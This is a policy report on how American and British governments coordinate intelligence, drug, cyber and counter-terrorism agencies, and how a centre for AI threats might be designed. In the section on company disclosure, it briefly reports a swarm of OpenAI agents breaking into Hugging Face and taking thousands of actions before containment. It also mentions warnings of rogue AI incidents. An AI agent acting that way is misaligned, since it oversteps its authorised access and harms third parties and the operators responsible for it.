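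The American Interest disagrees. It points out that nobody proposes to split the secretary of defense's job, which is much larger. In its view, the old director could have done the work if presidents had overruled the Pentagon and given him the authority. The coordinator lost the CIA, and with it the people who could carry out his initiatives when other departments refused to lend him good staff.

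Congress largely followed the commission's advice on separating the jobs, but gave the new official less power than the commission had recommended. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created the Director of National Intelligence and gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law, under the director. The table compares the main powers, where "tasking" means telling agencies what information to collect or analyse.

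| Power | Old director, before 2004 | Commission's proposal | 2004 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting budgets | Combined the agencies' requests | Submit one national budget, receive the money and share it out | Determines the national intelligence budget, but only takes part in preparing the military ones |
| Moving money | Needed the consent of the agency affected | Move it among national agencies as priorities change | Can move less than $150 million a year out of a department, and under 5% of its national intelligence funds, without its consent |
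| Choosing agency heads | Could object to some choices, but the secretary of defense could go ahead | Approve candidates and submit them to the president | Must agree before departments put forward names for most of the main posts, though disputes can go to the president |
| Moving staff | Narrow powers, with the agency's consent | Set common staff rules and help arrange postings across agencies | Can transfer people for up to two years, under procedures worked out with department heads |
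| Tasking | Set priorities for collection | Oversee joint centres that plan intelligence operations | Sets priorities and settles conflicts over collection, without command of the agencies' operations |

Section 1018 of the act also protects the departments by requiring the president to ensure that the director "respects and does not abrogate" their statutory responsibilities. Most of the agencies sit inside departments, so a cabinet secretary has a legal argument against many of the director's decisions. Three of the office's first leaders, John Negroponte, Michael McConnell and Michael Hayden, describe the effects in a 2024 essay with Edward Wittenstein in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. They write that department heads could stall staff transfers by objecting to them, and that the director had meaningful direction and control only over his own office.

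Their essay's admissions are more convincing because it appears in an issue with no contributions from critics of the act. The four still think a director with strong presidential support can overcome the legal obstacles. A presidential commission on weapons intelligence was similarly cautious in 2005. Its chapter *Leadership and Management* welcomed the director's new powers but called the act merely a framework and said the hard work was still to come.

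Even the CIA, over which the director arguably had the most authority, could resist. The act made both the director and the CIA's head responsible for relations with foreign intelligence services. In 2009 the third director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that normally went to the CIA's local chief. The CIA's head, Leon Panetta, told his staff to disregard Blair's order. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left office the following year.

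### The office after two decades

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (31 August 2026) strongly supports having a separate director. It agrees with George Tenet, the last person to hold the three jobs for any length of time, that there was a strong case that they were too much for one person. It also describes the director's role in aligning the agencies' priorities and producing joint assessments as valuable.

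But the committee has three concerns. One is that management of the agencies is inconsistent. One of its witnesses, Bruce Hoffman of the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled that in 2011 the 9/11 Commission's two chairs had criticised the director's role over budgets and staff as ambiguous. He said their concerns arguably remained.

The office has also grown far beyond the commission's plan for a staff of several hundred. It started with about 1,000 people from other parts of the intelligence agencies, including some 500 who had managed the wider community from the CIA. Congress authorised 500 more, and by 2024 the total was about 1,750. The former leaders writing for the CIA reply that this was still less than 1% of the agencies' government workforce. That is a fair defence against the charge of extravagance, but even a small office can slow work by adding another round of approval. The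 American Interest suggests that some of the growth probably came from separating the director from the CIA, because he could no longer use its staff as his own.

The committee's last concern is that the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA compete for the president's attention. By law the director is the president's principal intelligence adviser, but some presidents have preferred to listen to the head of the CIA. The committee found these tensions in nearly every administration, and found that lower-level staff were unsure who really led them. The evidence comes largely from interviews and testimony, so it cannot show how much the rivalry harmed the agencies' work.

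By the time of the review, the office was already much smaller. In August 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a cut that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) said would exceed 40% and save over $700 million a year. The ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave the reasons as the office's growth, tasks outside its mandate, and leaks and political bias in the intelligence agencies.

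Other counts show a smaller reduction. Defense One (2025) reported slightly fewer than 2,000 staff at the start of the administration and around 1,500 by that August, and calculated that the new cuts would bring the year's reduction to about 35%. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard approves plans to cut ODNI roles* (2025) reported a fall from roughly 1,800 to 1,300, or 28%.

Gabbard abolished two units, one of which studied long-term trends. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), she also planned to fold the centres for cyber threats, foreign influence, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity into the National Intelligence Council, the office's group of senior analysts. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that the office needed to shrink, but noted concerns that the cuts might damage its oversight and integration work.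 The director has also had a role in AI since October 2026, so the office took on a new subject soon after losing many of its staff.

Congress created the proliferation centre in the 2004 act and added biosecurity to its duties during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gabbard's office concluded that global health fell well outside its core mission. Being established by law did not keep the centre at full strength once the director thought it redundant.

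### The drug czar's budget power

Congress created another coordinator in 1988, when it set up the Office of National Drug Control Policy in the White House. Its director writes a national strategy for agencies as different as the Coast Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the health department, but commands none of them. The director does have the power of budget certification, the right to declare whether an agency's proposed budget is adequate for the strategy.

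Before the president's budget is complete, each agency sends the drug director its draft funding request for drug work. If the director finds it inadequate, he tells the agency in writing what money and programmes it should add. The agency must include these in its submission to the White House budget office, and may explain how the additions would affect its other work. The director then certifies the submission or refuses to, and Congress learns of any refusal.

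In November 1997 Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who was President Clinton's drug policy director, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget for 1999 because he wanted another $141 million in it. After a public dispute, the Pentagon agreed to provide part of the money. The former directors of central intelligence had complained about the Pentagon for decades but had no comparable way to force such a dispute into public view.

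Certification has limits. The drug director can use it to raise an agency's request, but the president and Congress still decide how much the agency gets. Refusing to certify a budget also means a public dispute with a cabinet secretary whom the president may prefer to support, so directors have rarely done it. Even an adequate budget can fund a bad plan, and agencies can comply with a strategy without solving the problem. American deaths from drug overdoses passed 100,000 a year in 2021, largely because of illegally made fentanyl, although this does not prove that certification failed.

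The office has also depended on presidents. Clinton cut its staff from 146 to 25 in 1993, then later made McCaffrey director and rebuilt the office. The director's legal powers stayed largely the same throughout, but an office of 25 could do little to examine the budgets of dozens of agencies.

### The National Cyber Director

The US National Cyber Director may be the closest model for an AI coordinator, because cyber security, like AI, involves every ministry and depends heavily on private companies. Congress created the post in January 2021 on the advice of a commission that had found nobody clearly in charge of cyber security. The Senate confirms the director, who advises the president, leads the coordination of national cyber strategy and may have up to 75 staff.

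The National Cyber Director reviews agencies' proposed cyber budgets and tells agency heads whether the proposals fit the national cyber strategy. Unlike the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, the cyber director cannot refuse to certify a budget. The first cyber director, Chris Inglis, partly made up for this by working with the White House budget office. From 2022, the two offices told agencies in a joint letter each year which cyber work to include in their budgets. Agencies had good reason to take the letter seriously, because the budget office would later examine their requests.

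The cyber director's office also wrote the national strategy of March 2023 and followed it with a plan that gave each task a responsible agency and a deadline, which made delays easier to see. But GAO found in 2024 that the documents lacked measures of results and estimates of cost for many of the tasks. Without measures of results, Congress may not be able to judge whether completed tasks have made networks safer.

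Under President Biden, the National Security Council also had a deputy national security adviser for cyber security, whose duties overlapped with those of the national cyber director. The White House therefore had two senior officials for a subject that Congress had tried to give to one. The overlap arose within months of the creation of the national cyber director's post, and it resembles the rivalry between the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA.

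### Which powers made agencies comply?

Coordinators have influenced agencies most reliably through the agencies' budgets, provided they could act before the budget was settled. McCaffrey did this with the Pentagon, and the cyber director did it through the budget office. The old intelligence directors, who mainly combined the agencies' requests, lacked this influence.

An AI coordinator would also have to contend with the Pentagon. The National Security Agency, which identifies covered frontier models, is part of the Pentagon and depends on it for funds. A coordinator who could only comment on the agency's AI budget would probably have little effect on its work.

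Control over careers can also change behaviour, though more slowly. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 required military officers to serve outside their own service to be promoted. The 9/11 Commission credited it with transforming the Defense Department's culture, and The American Interest, which is sceptical of most reorganisations, said it had achieved nearly all the integration worth having. Peters described separate service cultures in 2018, so "transforming" may be too strong, but the Act did give ambitious officers a personal reason to cooperate. The intelligence agencies later copied the idea for civilians, and some of the officials who ran that scheme now want a more formal, central system for senior leaders.

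By contrast, powers that depend on the agencies' agreement, such as the power to transfer intelligence staff, have achieved much less. Consultation on common policies persuaded some agencies, but the office's former leaders say that seeking consensus also delayed reforms and gave opponents chances to challenge the director.

The president's support can make up for many of these weaknesses while it lasts. When McConnell suggested that he need not attend every morning intelligence briefing in the Oval Office, Bush told him that his "informal authority" depended on being seen there, because other officials would notice who arrived first and left last. Yet *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009* (2010) finds that Bush's support for the 2004 reform had been only moderate, and that this set an important precedent. Blair had much the same legal powers as McConnell, but lost his dispute with the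 CIA once the White House sided with the agency.

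## Can a joint centre pool what separate agencies know?

A joint centre mainly tries to combine what agencies know, whereas a coordinator tries to change what they do. The centres that the United States and Britain founded in 2003 have largely succeeded in combining it. But analysts can have the relevant reports and still miss a plot, as they did before the attempted bombing of an airliner in December 2009. A centre for AI would face the further difficulty that private companies hold most of the information it would need.

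### How the analysts work

Many of a joint centre's analysts are on secondment from other agencies, often for about two years. Each brings contacts at the home agency and usually access to its databases. An analyst from the FBI can look up a name in the bureau's case files while a colleague from the CIA checks it against reports from abroad. Together, the analysts at the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) can reach some 30 separate government networks.

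Even in a joint centre, not everyone can see all the information. Agencies restrict reports that could expose an informant, and the law limits what foreign-intelligence officers may read about citizens. Much therefore depends on whether the people who hold related information talk to each other.

The analysts then write a common assessment. Without one, a minister may receive three reports on the same threat with three different conclusions and have little basis for choosing between them. But to reach agreement, analysts may drop a minority view that later turns out to be right.

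Managers at the home agency decide whether to promote a seconded analyst, although they have seen little of the analyst's recent work. Ambitious people may avoid secondment for this reason, and those who accept it have a motive not to embarrass the agency they will return to. The 9/11 Commission wanted the head of the NCTC to have authority to evaluate everyone posted there. Its report also observed, as the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence recalls, that officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing information wrongly and could expect few rewards for sharing it well.

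### The American centre and its predecessor

President Bush announced the Terrorist Threat Integration Center in January 2003, and it opened that May. It sat at CIA headquarters, drew staff from many agencies and reported to the Director of Central Intelligence. It had the main responsibility for analysing terrorism but had no authority over operations.

It also competed with similar units elsewhere in government. The CIA kept its own Counterterrorist Center, the Pentagon and Homeland Security each had an analytical unit, and the FBI was building one. The 9/11 Commission objected that there were too few experienced analysts and linguists to staff them all, and that each unit made its own demands on the National Security Agency.

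The 9/11 Commission's deeper complaint was that agencies cooperated without acting jointly. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. When they act jointly, people from different backgrounds define the problem together from the start. In the cases it examined from before September 2001, nobody was firmly in charge and able to draw on intelligence from across the government and assign each agency its part.

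The commission described how a better centre would handle a hypothetical case. The National Security Agency learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre's analysts work out who he is and where he may be going. Its planners then ask the CIA to follow the case overseas, Homeland Security to watch the points of entry, and the FBI to handle the case within the United States. The planners track progress and revise the plan, while the agencies carry out the work. An agency head who objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president.

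Bush created the NCTC by executive order in August 2004, and it absorbed the older centre. Under the intelligence act of that December, the NCTC may assign roles and responsibilities to other agencies, but it may not direct the execution of counter-terrorism operations. The commission had also wanted the NCTC's head to approve who ran the agencies' counter-terrorism units, so that the centre would not join other bodies with "great nominal authority and little real power", but Congress left out this approval power.

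The NCTC's main task also excludes intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorism, which Congress left to the FBI. In May 2026 Bruce Hoffman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the House committee that the legal bar on the centre acting against domestic terrorism was "a dangerous anachronism". A similar boundary would be a nuisance in a centre for AI, because investigators may not know for weeks whether someone misusing a model through a false account is at home or abroad.

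### The airliner that nearly blew up

Two attacks late in 2009 tested the new arrangements in different ways. In November an army major, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but according to reports at the time, not all the agencies knew this. The NCTC was supposed to prevent this kind of failure to share information.

The second case casts more doubt on the value of sharing. On Christmas Day Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear as his flight from Amsterdam approached Detroit. It failed to detonate properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

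Five weeks earlier, his father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, and the NCTC entered the son's name in its database of terrorist identities, but officials thought the evidence too weak to put him on the watchlist used to screen or stop passengers. Because of a misspelling, the State Department did not notice that he held a valid American visa. Intelligence agencies had separate reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack.

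The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence notes that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had access to information about Abdulmutallab, but that nobody connected it. President Obama called this a failure "to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had". His officials found that the staff responsible for watchlists had not searched all the databases open to them. They also found that a finished intelligence report had gone out late and that some searches on Abdulmutallab's name appeared to have been incomplete or faulty.

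The clues look much clearer in hindsight than they did to analysts, who saw them among thousands of other reports. Warnings from worried relatives are also not always right. Still, Obama's remedy suggests what had gone wrong. In January 2010 he ordered the agencies to assign specific responsibility for pursuing leads on high-priority threats, and the NCTC formed teams to do so. The agencies already had access to the reports, but nobody had the time and the duty to follow a weak lead until it grew stronger or came to nothing. The commission had found a similar gap in how the agencies had worked in 2001.

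Former officials still disagree somewhat about what the main difficulty is. In AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, David Cattler, a former director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, thinks information now moves well enough but institutions struggle to reach a common understanding of it quickly. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, doubts that agencies are ready to share their raw information widely, because they want to protect their sources. Both may be right, since finished reports can circulate freely while the raw records, where an analyst might find a misspelled name, stay with the agency that collected them.

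AI could help with the searches but would also produce false alarms. Cattler raises a less familiar problem, which is that allies using different models may draw different conclusions from nearly the same data and then have to reconcile them.

### How long should a centre keep innocent people's data?

In March 2012 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the NCTC issued new rules on data, partly in response to the two attacks. Previously, the centre had to delete information about Americans within 180 days if it found no link to terrorism. The new rules let it copy whole databases from other departments, keep the records for up to five years and search them for patterns.

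The argument for keeping data longer is that a record can become meaningful later. For example, a visa application may look innocent until the applicant's father warns an embassy about the applicant. The objection is that nearly everyone in such a database is innocent and gave the government their information for another purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that Mary Ellen Callahan, then chief privacy officer at Homeland Security, had opposed the change internally. She saw it as a fundamental change in how the government dealt with the public.

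The Detroit case only weakly supports the rules. The warning was five weeks old, well within the old limit, and the analysts' main failure was not searching the information they had. The House committee leaves open whether the centre has struck the right balance between security and privacy. That balance would be harder for an AI centre to strike, because people tell chatbots things they would never put on a visa form.

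### A favourable verdict in a bad year

In August 2026 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NCTC, despite some "hiccups", was the effective organisation that Americans deserve. The committee thought the centre worked better as an independent body than it would inside another agency. It argued that no organisation can stop every attack, that many attackers had acted without direction from a foreign group, and that the centre's successes often have to stay secret. These points are fair, but they make the centre's effectiveness as hard to check as any claim that Homeland Security has prevented attacks.

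However, the same review found that agencies have recently been writing more reports for their own leaders that other agencies cannot see, and that they still share too little with departments outside the intelligence community, such as Agriculture and Commerce. That gap would matter for AI because Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government.

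The NCTC's director, Joe Kent, resigned in March over the war with Iran and Joe Weirsky became acting director, according to CBS News' *Trump aide Sebastian Gorka signals he's interested in top counterterrorism post*. In May, Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) described the centre as "still reeling from a year of upheavals". The Senate's intelligence committee planned to question Weirsky, by then the nominee for permanent director, on 18 November, according to Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026). By that date the centre had gone about eight months without a confirmed director.

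### Britain's threat levels

Britain opened its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre in June 2003 at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service. Its analysts come from the police, the intelligence agencies and several government departments, and its head answers to the head of MI5. Its task is narrower than the NCTC's because it assesses threats and leaves others to plan the response.

The centre's best-known product is the national threat level, which has been public since 2006. The five levels run from "low", when an attack is highly unlikely, through "moderate", "substantial" and "severe" to "critical", when one is highly likely in the near future. The centre's analysts, not ministers, set the level. Unlike longer assessments, the threat level gives the manager of an airport or a stadium a single word to act on without seeing secret intelligence.

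A one-word assessment can also be wrong, or at least badly timed. The centre lowered its assessment of the threat in May 2005, some weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. It had pooled what the agencies knew, but none of them knew about this plot. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found the decision reasonable given the intelligence at the time, and thought it unlikely to have made the emergency services less alert.

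Britain has now applied the model to AI. On 13 October 2026 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, also inside MI5. He said its assessments will "separate the bluster from the realities" (Rediff, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). Its partners are the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities (UA.News, *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*). McCallum wants to avoid conflicting assessments from different agencies. The government will still decide how to respond.

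In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, thought the new centre made sense, but it is too new to have a record. All the partners on that list are public bodies, so a lot will depend on what AI companies tell them. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned members of parliament that same week that there might be more incidents with rogue AI.

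### A fusion centre for AI threats

The most detailed American proposal would include the companies. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, published it in July 2026, soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls that episode a "pickup game", in which officials and companies improvised the rules because they had no shared facts.

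She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would follow the NCTC's model for legal powers, secure facilities and protection of Americans' data. Companies would report signs of dangerous use, and the government would give them secret intelligence about who might be trying to misuse their models. The centre would combine the two into risk assessments and test frontier models against classified information. It would also judge whether particular scientific data are too dangerous to publish, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

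Companies will not report much if they expect to suffer for it, so Hersman wants a firewall to stop anyone using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Companies that took part in good faith would also have some protection from liability. They would send patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not trade secrets or records that identify users.

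Aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, NASA has collected pilots' reports of unsafe incidents for the aviation regulator and removed their names. NASA cannot punish pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI firewall would need such exceptions too, because shielding a company that reports its own mistake seems much more reasonable than shielding a user who is trying to make a pathogen.

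The centre would have a small core of staff with high security clearances, and would give other people one-time briefings on particular secrets when necessary. Clearances are slow and go only to American citizens, and many AI researchers are foreigners, so the centre would write less secret versions of its reports for wider use. Companies would share the cost and lend experts, which would help with the large gap between government and industry pay. These experts would have divided loyalties, as seconded staff usually do, and the conflict might be worse if they owned shares in the company whose model they were assessing. Hersman would also give the companies a part in governing the centre, which makes the conflict harder to resolve.

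She sensibly advises filling gaps first rather than centralising everything. Companies and officials already have channels for exchanging warnings about hacking but almost none for biological threats, so she would start with biological threats and add other subjects later. CAISI and the existing industry groups would continue their unclassified work. This approach avoids some of the trouble Homeland Security had when it took in 22 agencies at once, but judging by the NCTC's early years, a new centre may still have to compete with older offices for the same few experts.

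### Would it have caught the next Abdulmutallab?

A person might ask one company's model about growing a virus and another's about spraying it, while an intelligence agency has a vague report of a plot. The table compares each step in this example with what happened in 2009.

| Step | Detroit case, 2009 | The centre that Hersman proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A warning arrives | The father went to an embassy, which reported it | A company must notice the misuse and choose to report it |
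| Analysts connect it with other reports | They had access, but did not complete the searches | They may be unable to match accounts if companies remove users' identities |
| Someone pursues the lead | Nobody had a clear duty to do so | The proposal does not assign this duty |
| Someone acts | Officials could have withdrawn his visa or kept him off the flight | A company can close the account; police may need an exception to the firewall |

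The centre would clearly help with the first step, since companies now have no regular way to send such warnings to people with access to secret intelligence. The second step is harder because analysts could have found Abdulmutallab by matching a name across databases, but Hersman's privacy rule would remove the names. Companies might solve this by sending coded identifiers that only a court or an independent officer could unlock. The third step would be easy to fix if the centre gave each serious lead to a named analyst with a deadline.

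A joint centre also has less power over its sources when private companies own the information. A president can order the CIA to open its files to the NCTC, but without new laws the government has to persuade a company to share, and the company may have good legal reasons to refuse. Competitors who pool information risk breaking antitrust law. A laboratory that passes on weapons-related findings may break export controls and face civil or criminal penalties, so it may be safer for the laboratory to say nothing. Hersman thinks that a formal body with a clear mandate would reduce these risks, but that Congress may need to act on the export rules.

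Companies can also keep quiet about incidents that stay inside their own systems. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), points out that they face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. Sometimes a company does not know what has happened. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. A centre that relied only on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing during those days, but a report from Hugging Face might at least have prompted it to start asking questions.

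### A weekly council instead

That account comes from an essay by Jen Easterly, who led CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, from 2021 to 2025. She proposes something lighter, an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do now if it were true.

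Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. She points to a group at CISA that brought rival technology companies together to share threat information and plan defences, and admits that the work was hard and imperfect. Unlike that group, her council would send a classified assessment each week to a single senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

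This deals with the weakness of 2009 better than Hersman's plan does, because one person would have to decide what to do next. But busy executives and officials cannot search databases, and a week is a long time in an AI incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions before the company contained them. A council would still need analysts working every day to find leads and prepare evidence, so the two ideas fit together fairly well.

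The choice of official would matter a great deal. Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, already leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which first met in October (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He was also due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The 9/11 Commission thought three jobs were too many for one intelligence chief.

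## How did Britain coordinate departments on terrorism and on pandemics?

A joint centre can tell ministers how serious a threat is, but someone still has to persuade schools, hospitals, police forces and airports to act on it. For terrorism, Britain left its agencies where they were and wrote one strategy for all of them. In 2007 it made a unit in the Home Office, the interior ministry, responsible for that strategy. This seems to have worked fairly well against plots but less well for longer-term work. Britain also made one ministry responsible for pandemic preparation, but the results were much worse, probably in part because ministers rarely had to think about pandemics.

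### One strategy with four strands

Sir David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became Britain's first Security and Intelligence Coordinator in 2002. He worked in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and was responsible for a new counter-terrorism strategy called CONTEST. Drafting began in November 2002, according to Gearson and Rosemont's *CONTEST as Strategy* (2015), and the government kept the strategy secret until 2006. The campaign group SACC obtained an early version that is only nine pages long (SACC, *Whitehall releases 2003 Counter Terrorism Strategy*, 2016).

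CONTEST aims to reduce the risk from terrorism so that people can "go about their lives freely and with confidence". Gearson and Rosemont point out that it has never aimed to eradicate terrorism. Reducing risk is a sensible aim for a plan that many departments share, because officials can discuss how much a measure lowers the risk and whether it is worth the cost.

The strategy has four strands. The last column of the table gives some results the government reported in the Home Office's *The Government Reply to the Ninth Report from the Home Affairs Committee* (2009).

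| Strand | Aim | Who does much of the work | Reported in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Stop terrorist attacks | MI5, police, prosecutors | Almost 200 convictions and over a dozen disrupted plots |
| Prevent | Stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism | Councils, schools, police | Community work that reached more than 40,000 people |
| Protect | Make targets harder to attack | Border staff, transport operators, venue owners | Trials of explosives-detection dogs on the railways |
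| Prepare | Limit the harm that an attack does | Emergency services, hospitals, councils | More than 900 training exercises |

Each strand has a senior official in charge and its own programmes, and one department can work on several strands. The education department, for example, trains school staff to deal with signs of radicalisation (Prevent), advises on investigations that involve young people (Pursue) and helps schools plan for an attack (Protect and Prepare), according to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025). An education official can therefore see which parts of the strategy concern schools without mastering all of counter-terrorism.

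Success was harder to measure. A conviction is some evidence of success, but reaching 40,000 people does not show that any of them would otherwise have become terrorists, nor does the number of exercises show whether the emergency services learned from them.

### Why the Home Office took over

In October 2005, three months after the London bombings, a newspaper published extracts from a leaked review of CONTEST by the prime minister's Delivery Unit. The reviewers had found no clear leadership, weak accountability and little measurement of results. The strategy was more than two years old by then, so writing it down had not been enough to make departments carry it out.

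In August 2006 the police broke up a plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic. Tony Blair then asked the home secretary, John Reid, to review the system. Reid had his officials draw a chart of who answered to whom, which confirmed how incoherent the arrangements were, according to Johnston (2007), the home affairs editor of the Daily Telegraph.

On 29 March 2007 Blair announced an Office for Security and Counter-Terrorism (OSCT) in the Home Office, which took over CONTEST from the Cabinet Office. He also moved prisons and probation to a new Ministry of Justice, so that the home secretary could concentrate more on security. A new committee of ministers would meet monthly under the prime minister, and the home secretary would hold a weekly meeting on threats to Britain.

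Blair's statement (BBC News, *In full*, 2007) gave the OSCT "overall responsibility" for the strategy. But it left every other minister's duties unchanged, and the intelligence agencies kept their reporting lines. The OSCT could therefore write the plan, check progress and take disputes to the ministers' committee, but it could not give orders to other departments.

Johnston was sceptical. He called these "changes of process" and reported that people working in counter-terrorism expected no difference to their jobs. But he thought ministers would find the system easier to understand.

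The Elcano Royal Institute's *A Critical Analysis of Recent Developments in UK Counter-terrorism Policies* gives an example of how much the OSCT depended on other departments. In June 2007 two car bombs failed to explode in London, and two men drove a burning jeep into Glasgow Airport. Several of the people police investigated were foreign doctors working in British hospitals. That year, problems with a training scheme led hospitals to take on hundreds of junior doctors before their security checks were complete. The institute does not claim that better checks would have exposed the plotters, but the OSCT would have needed the health department's help to get hospitals to check doctors earlier.

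### Who controlled the money?

Unlike the American drug director, the OSCT had no right to declare another department's budget inadequate. Instead, the government tried to make ministers settle counter-terrorism spending together. Its *National Security Strategy* (2008) announced a single security and intelligence budget across departments and agencies. Annual spending on counter-terrorism and intelligence had risen from £1 billion in 2001 to £2.5 billion, and the government planned to spend £3.5 billion by 2010–11.

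Accounts differ on how much power this gave the centre. McSmith (2007), in *Home Office*, a report for The Independent, wrote that a Cabinet committee under the next prime minister, Gordon Brown, would break with Whitehall tradition by distributing the money. The trade publication IFSEC Global described the committee's job as reviewing the spending plans once a year, a much weaker power. Under either account, ministers made the final decision, not the OSCT.

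The office had more influence over work that it funded. In 2017 it had a budget of £947 million, which the Home Office planned to cut to £896 million over two years (Police Professional's *New funding for CT policing but security office faces £50 million cuts*). The Home Office also pays some councils to carry out Prevent. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in March 2026 that the department bases this funding on a yearly assessment of which areas face the highest threat from radicalisation (Parallel Parliament's *Counter-terrorism* (2026)). A council that wants the money has good reason to cooperate, even though it does not answer to the home secretary.

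On 1 April 2021 the Home Office merged the OSCT with three teams working on economic crime, cyber policy and organised crime to form the Homeland Security Group, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021). A smaller CONTEST Unit in the Home Office now monitors how departments carry out the strategy. The job of leading on terrorism has survived for almost 20 years under several prime ministers, though no law required it.

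### How well has CONTEST worked?

The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, examined the counter-terrorism system in 2009. It was sceptical at first because responsibility seemed diffuse and no single person was in charge. After taking evidence, it concluded that the system was as "joined-up" as any government could expect. The government agreed, and argued that a single counter-terrorism department might become "a large and ineffective bureaucracy". The committee heard much of its evidence in private, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement.

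Gearson and Rosemont were less impressed six years later. They found that in practice the Home Office wrote the policy largely by itself and involved other departments only when it needed them. They thought officials dealt well with immediate threats but had trouble looking beyond them. They considered Prevent, the role of the armed forces and cooperation with private companies the least developed parts of the policy. Poor cooperation with companies would be a serious weakness in a similar unit for AI.

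The figures on attacks are fairly encouraging. MI5 and the police disrupted 43 plots between March 2017 and March 2025, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) recorded nine attacks in Britain since 2018, which killed six people. In *How the UK managed counter-terrorism after 9/11*, Omand judged that the strategy had met its aim of keeping life normal, though he is not a neutral witness. The police and MI5 also expanded greatly in these years, so they might have stopped most of the plots even without a common strategy.

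#### The Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena. Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, led a public inquiry, which reported in three volumes between 2021 and 2023. He found failures in all four strands.

MI5 had received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the attack. Saunders concluded that MI5 had missed a significant chance to act that might have prevented the bombing. An officer who saw one of the pieces of intelligence should have discussed it with colleagues straight away and written it up the same day. Saunders also thought that someone should have referred Abedi to Prevent in 2015 or 2016, though he doubted that Abedi would have cooperated. Security staff at the arena also missed chances to stop him on the night.

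The emergency response was even more clearly a failure of coordination. The police commander declared an emergency because he suspected that gunmen might be at large, but he did not tell the ambulance and fire services. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena, and very few paramedics went into the room where the bomb had exploded. One victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care. A joint exercise for a terrorist attack only a year earlier had exposed some of the same problems.

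Parliament later passed a law requiring many public venues to plan for an attack, which filled a gap that years of voluntary advice had left in Protect.

#### The arguments over Prevent

Prevent is the most disputed strand because it deals with people who have not committed a crime. Since 2015 the law has required schools, hospitals, councils and prisons to consider how to stop people being drawn into terrorism. A teacher worried about a pupil can refer the pupil to Prevent, and officials may then offer a mentor or other help.

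Civil liberties groups argue that this turns teachers and doctors into informants, relies on a vague idea of extremism and treats Muslims as suspects. The early CONTEST paper gives the last complaint some support. According to SACC, it listed preventing "the radicalisation of Muslim youth" as a task on which the government needed to do more. If families come to distrust the programme, they may stop asking for help, and it would then lose one of its best sources of early warnings.

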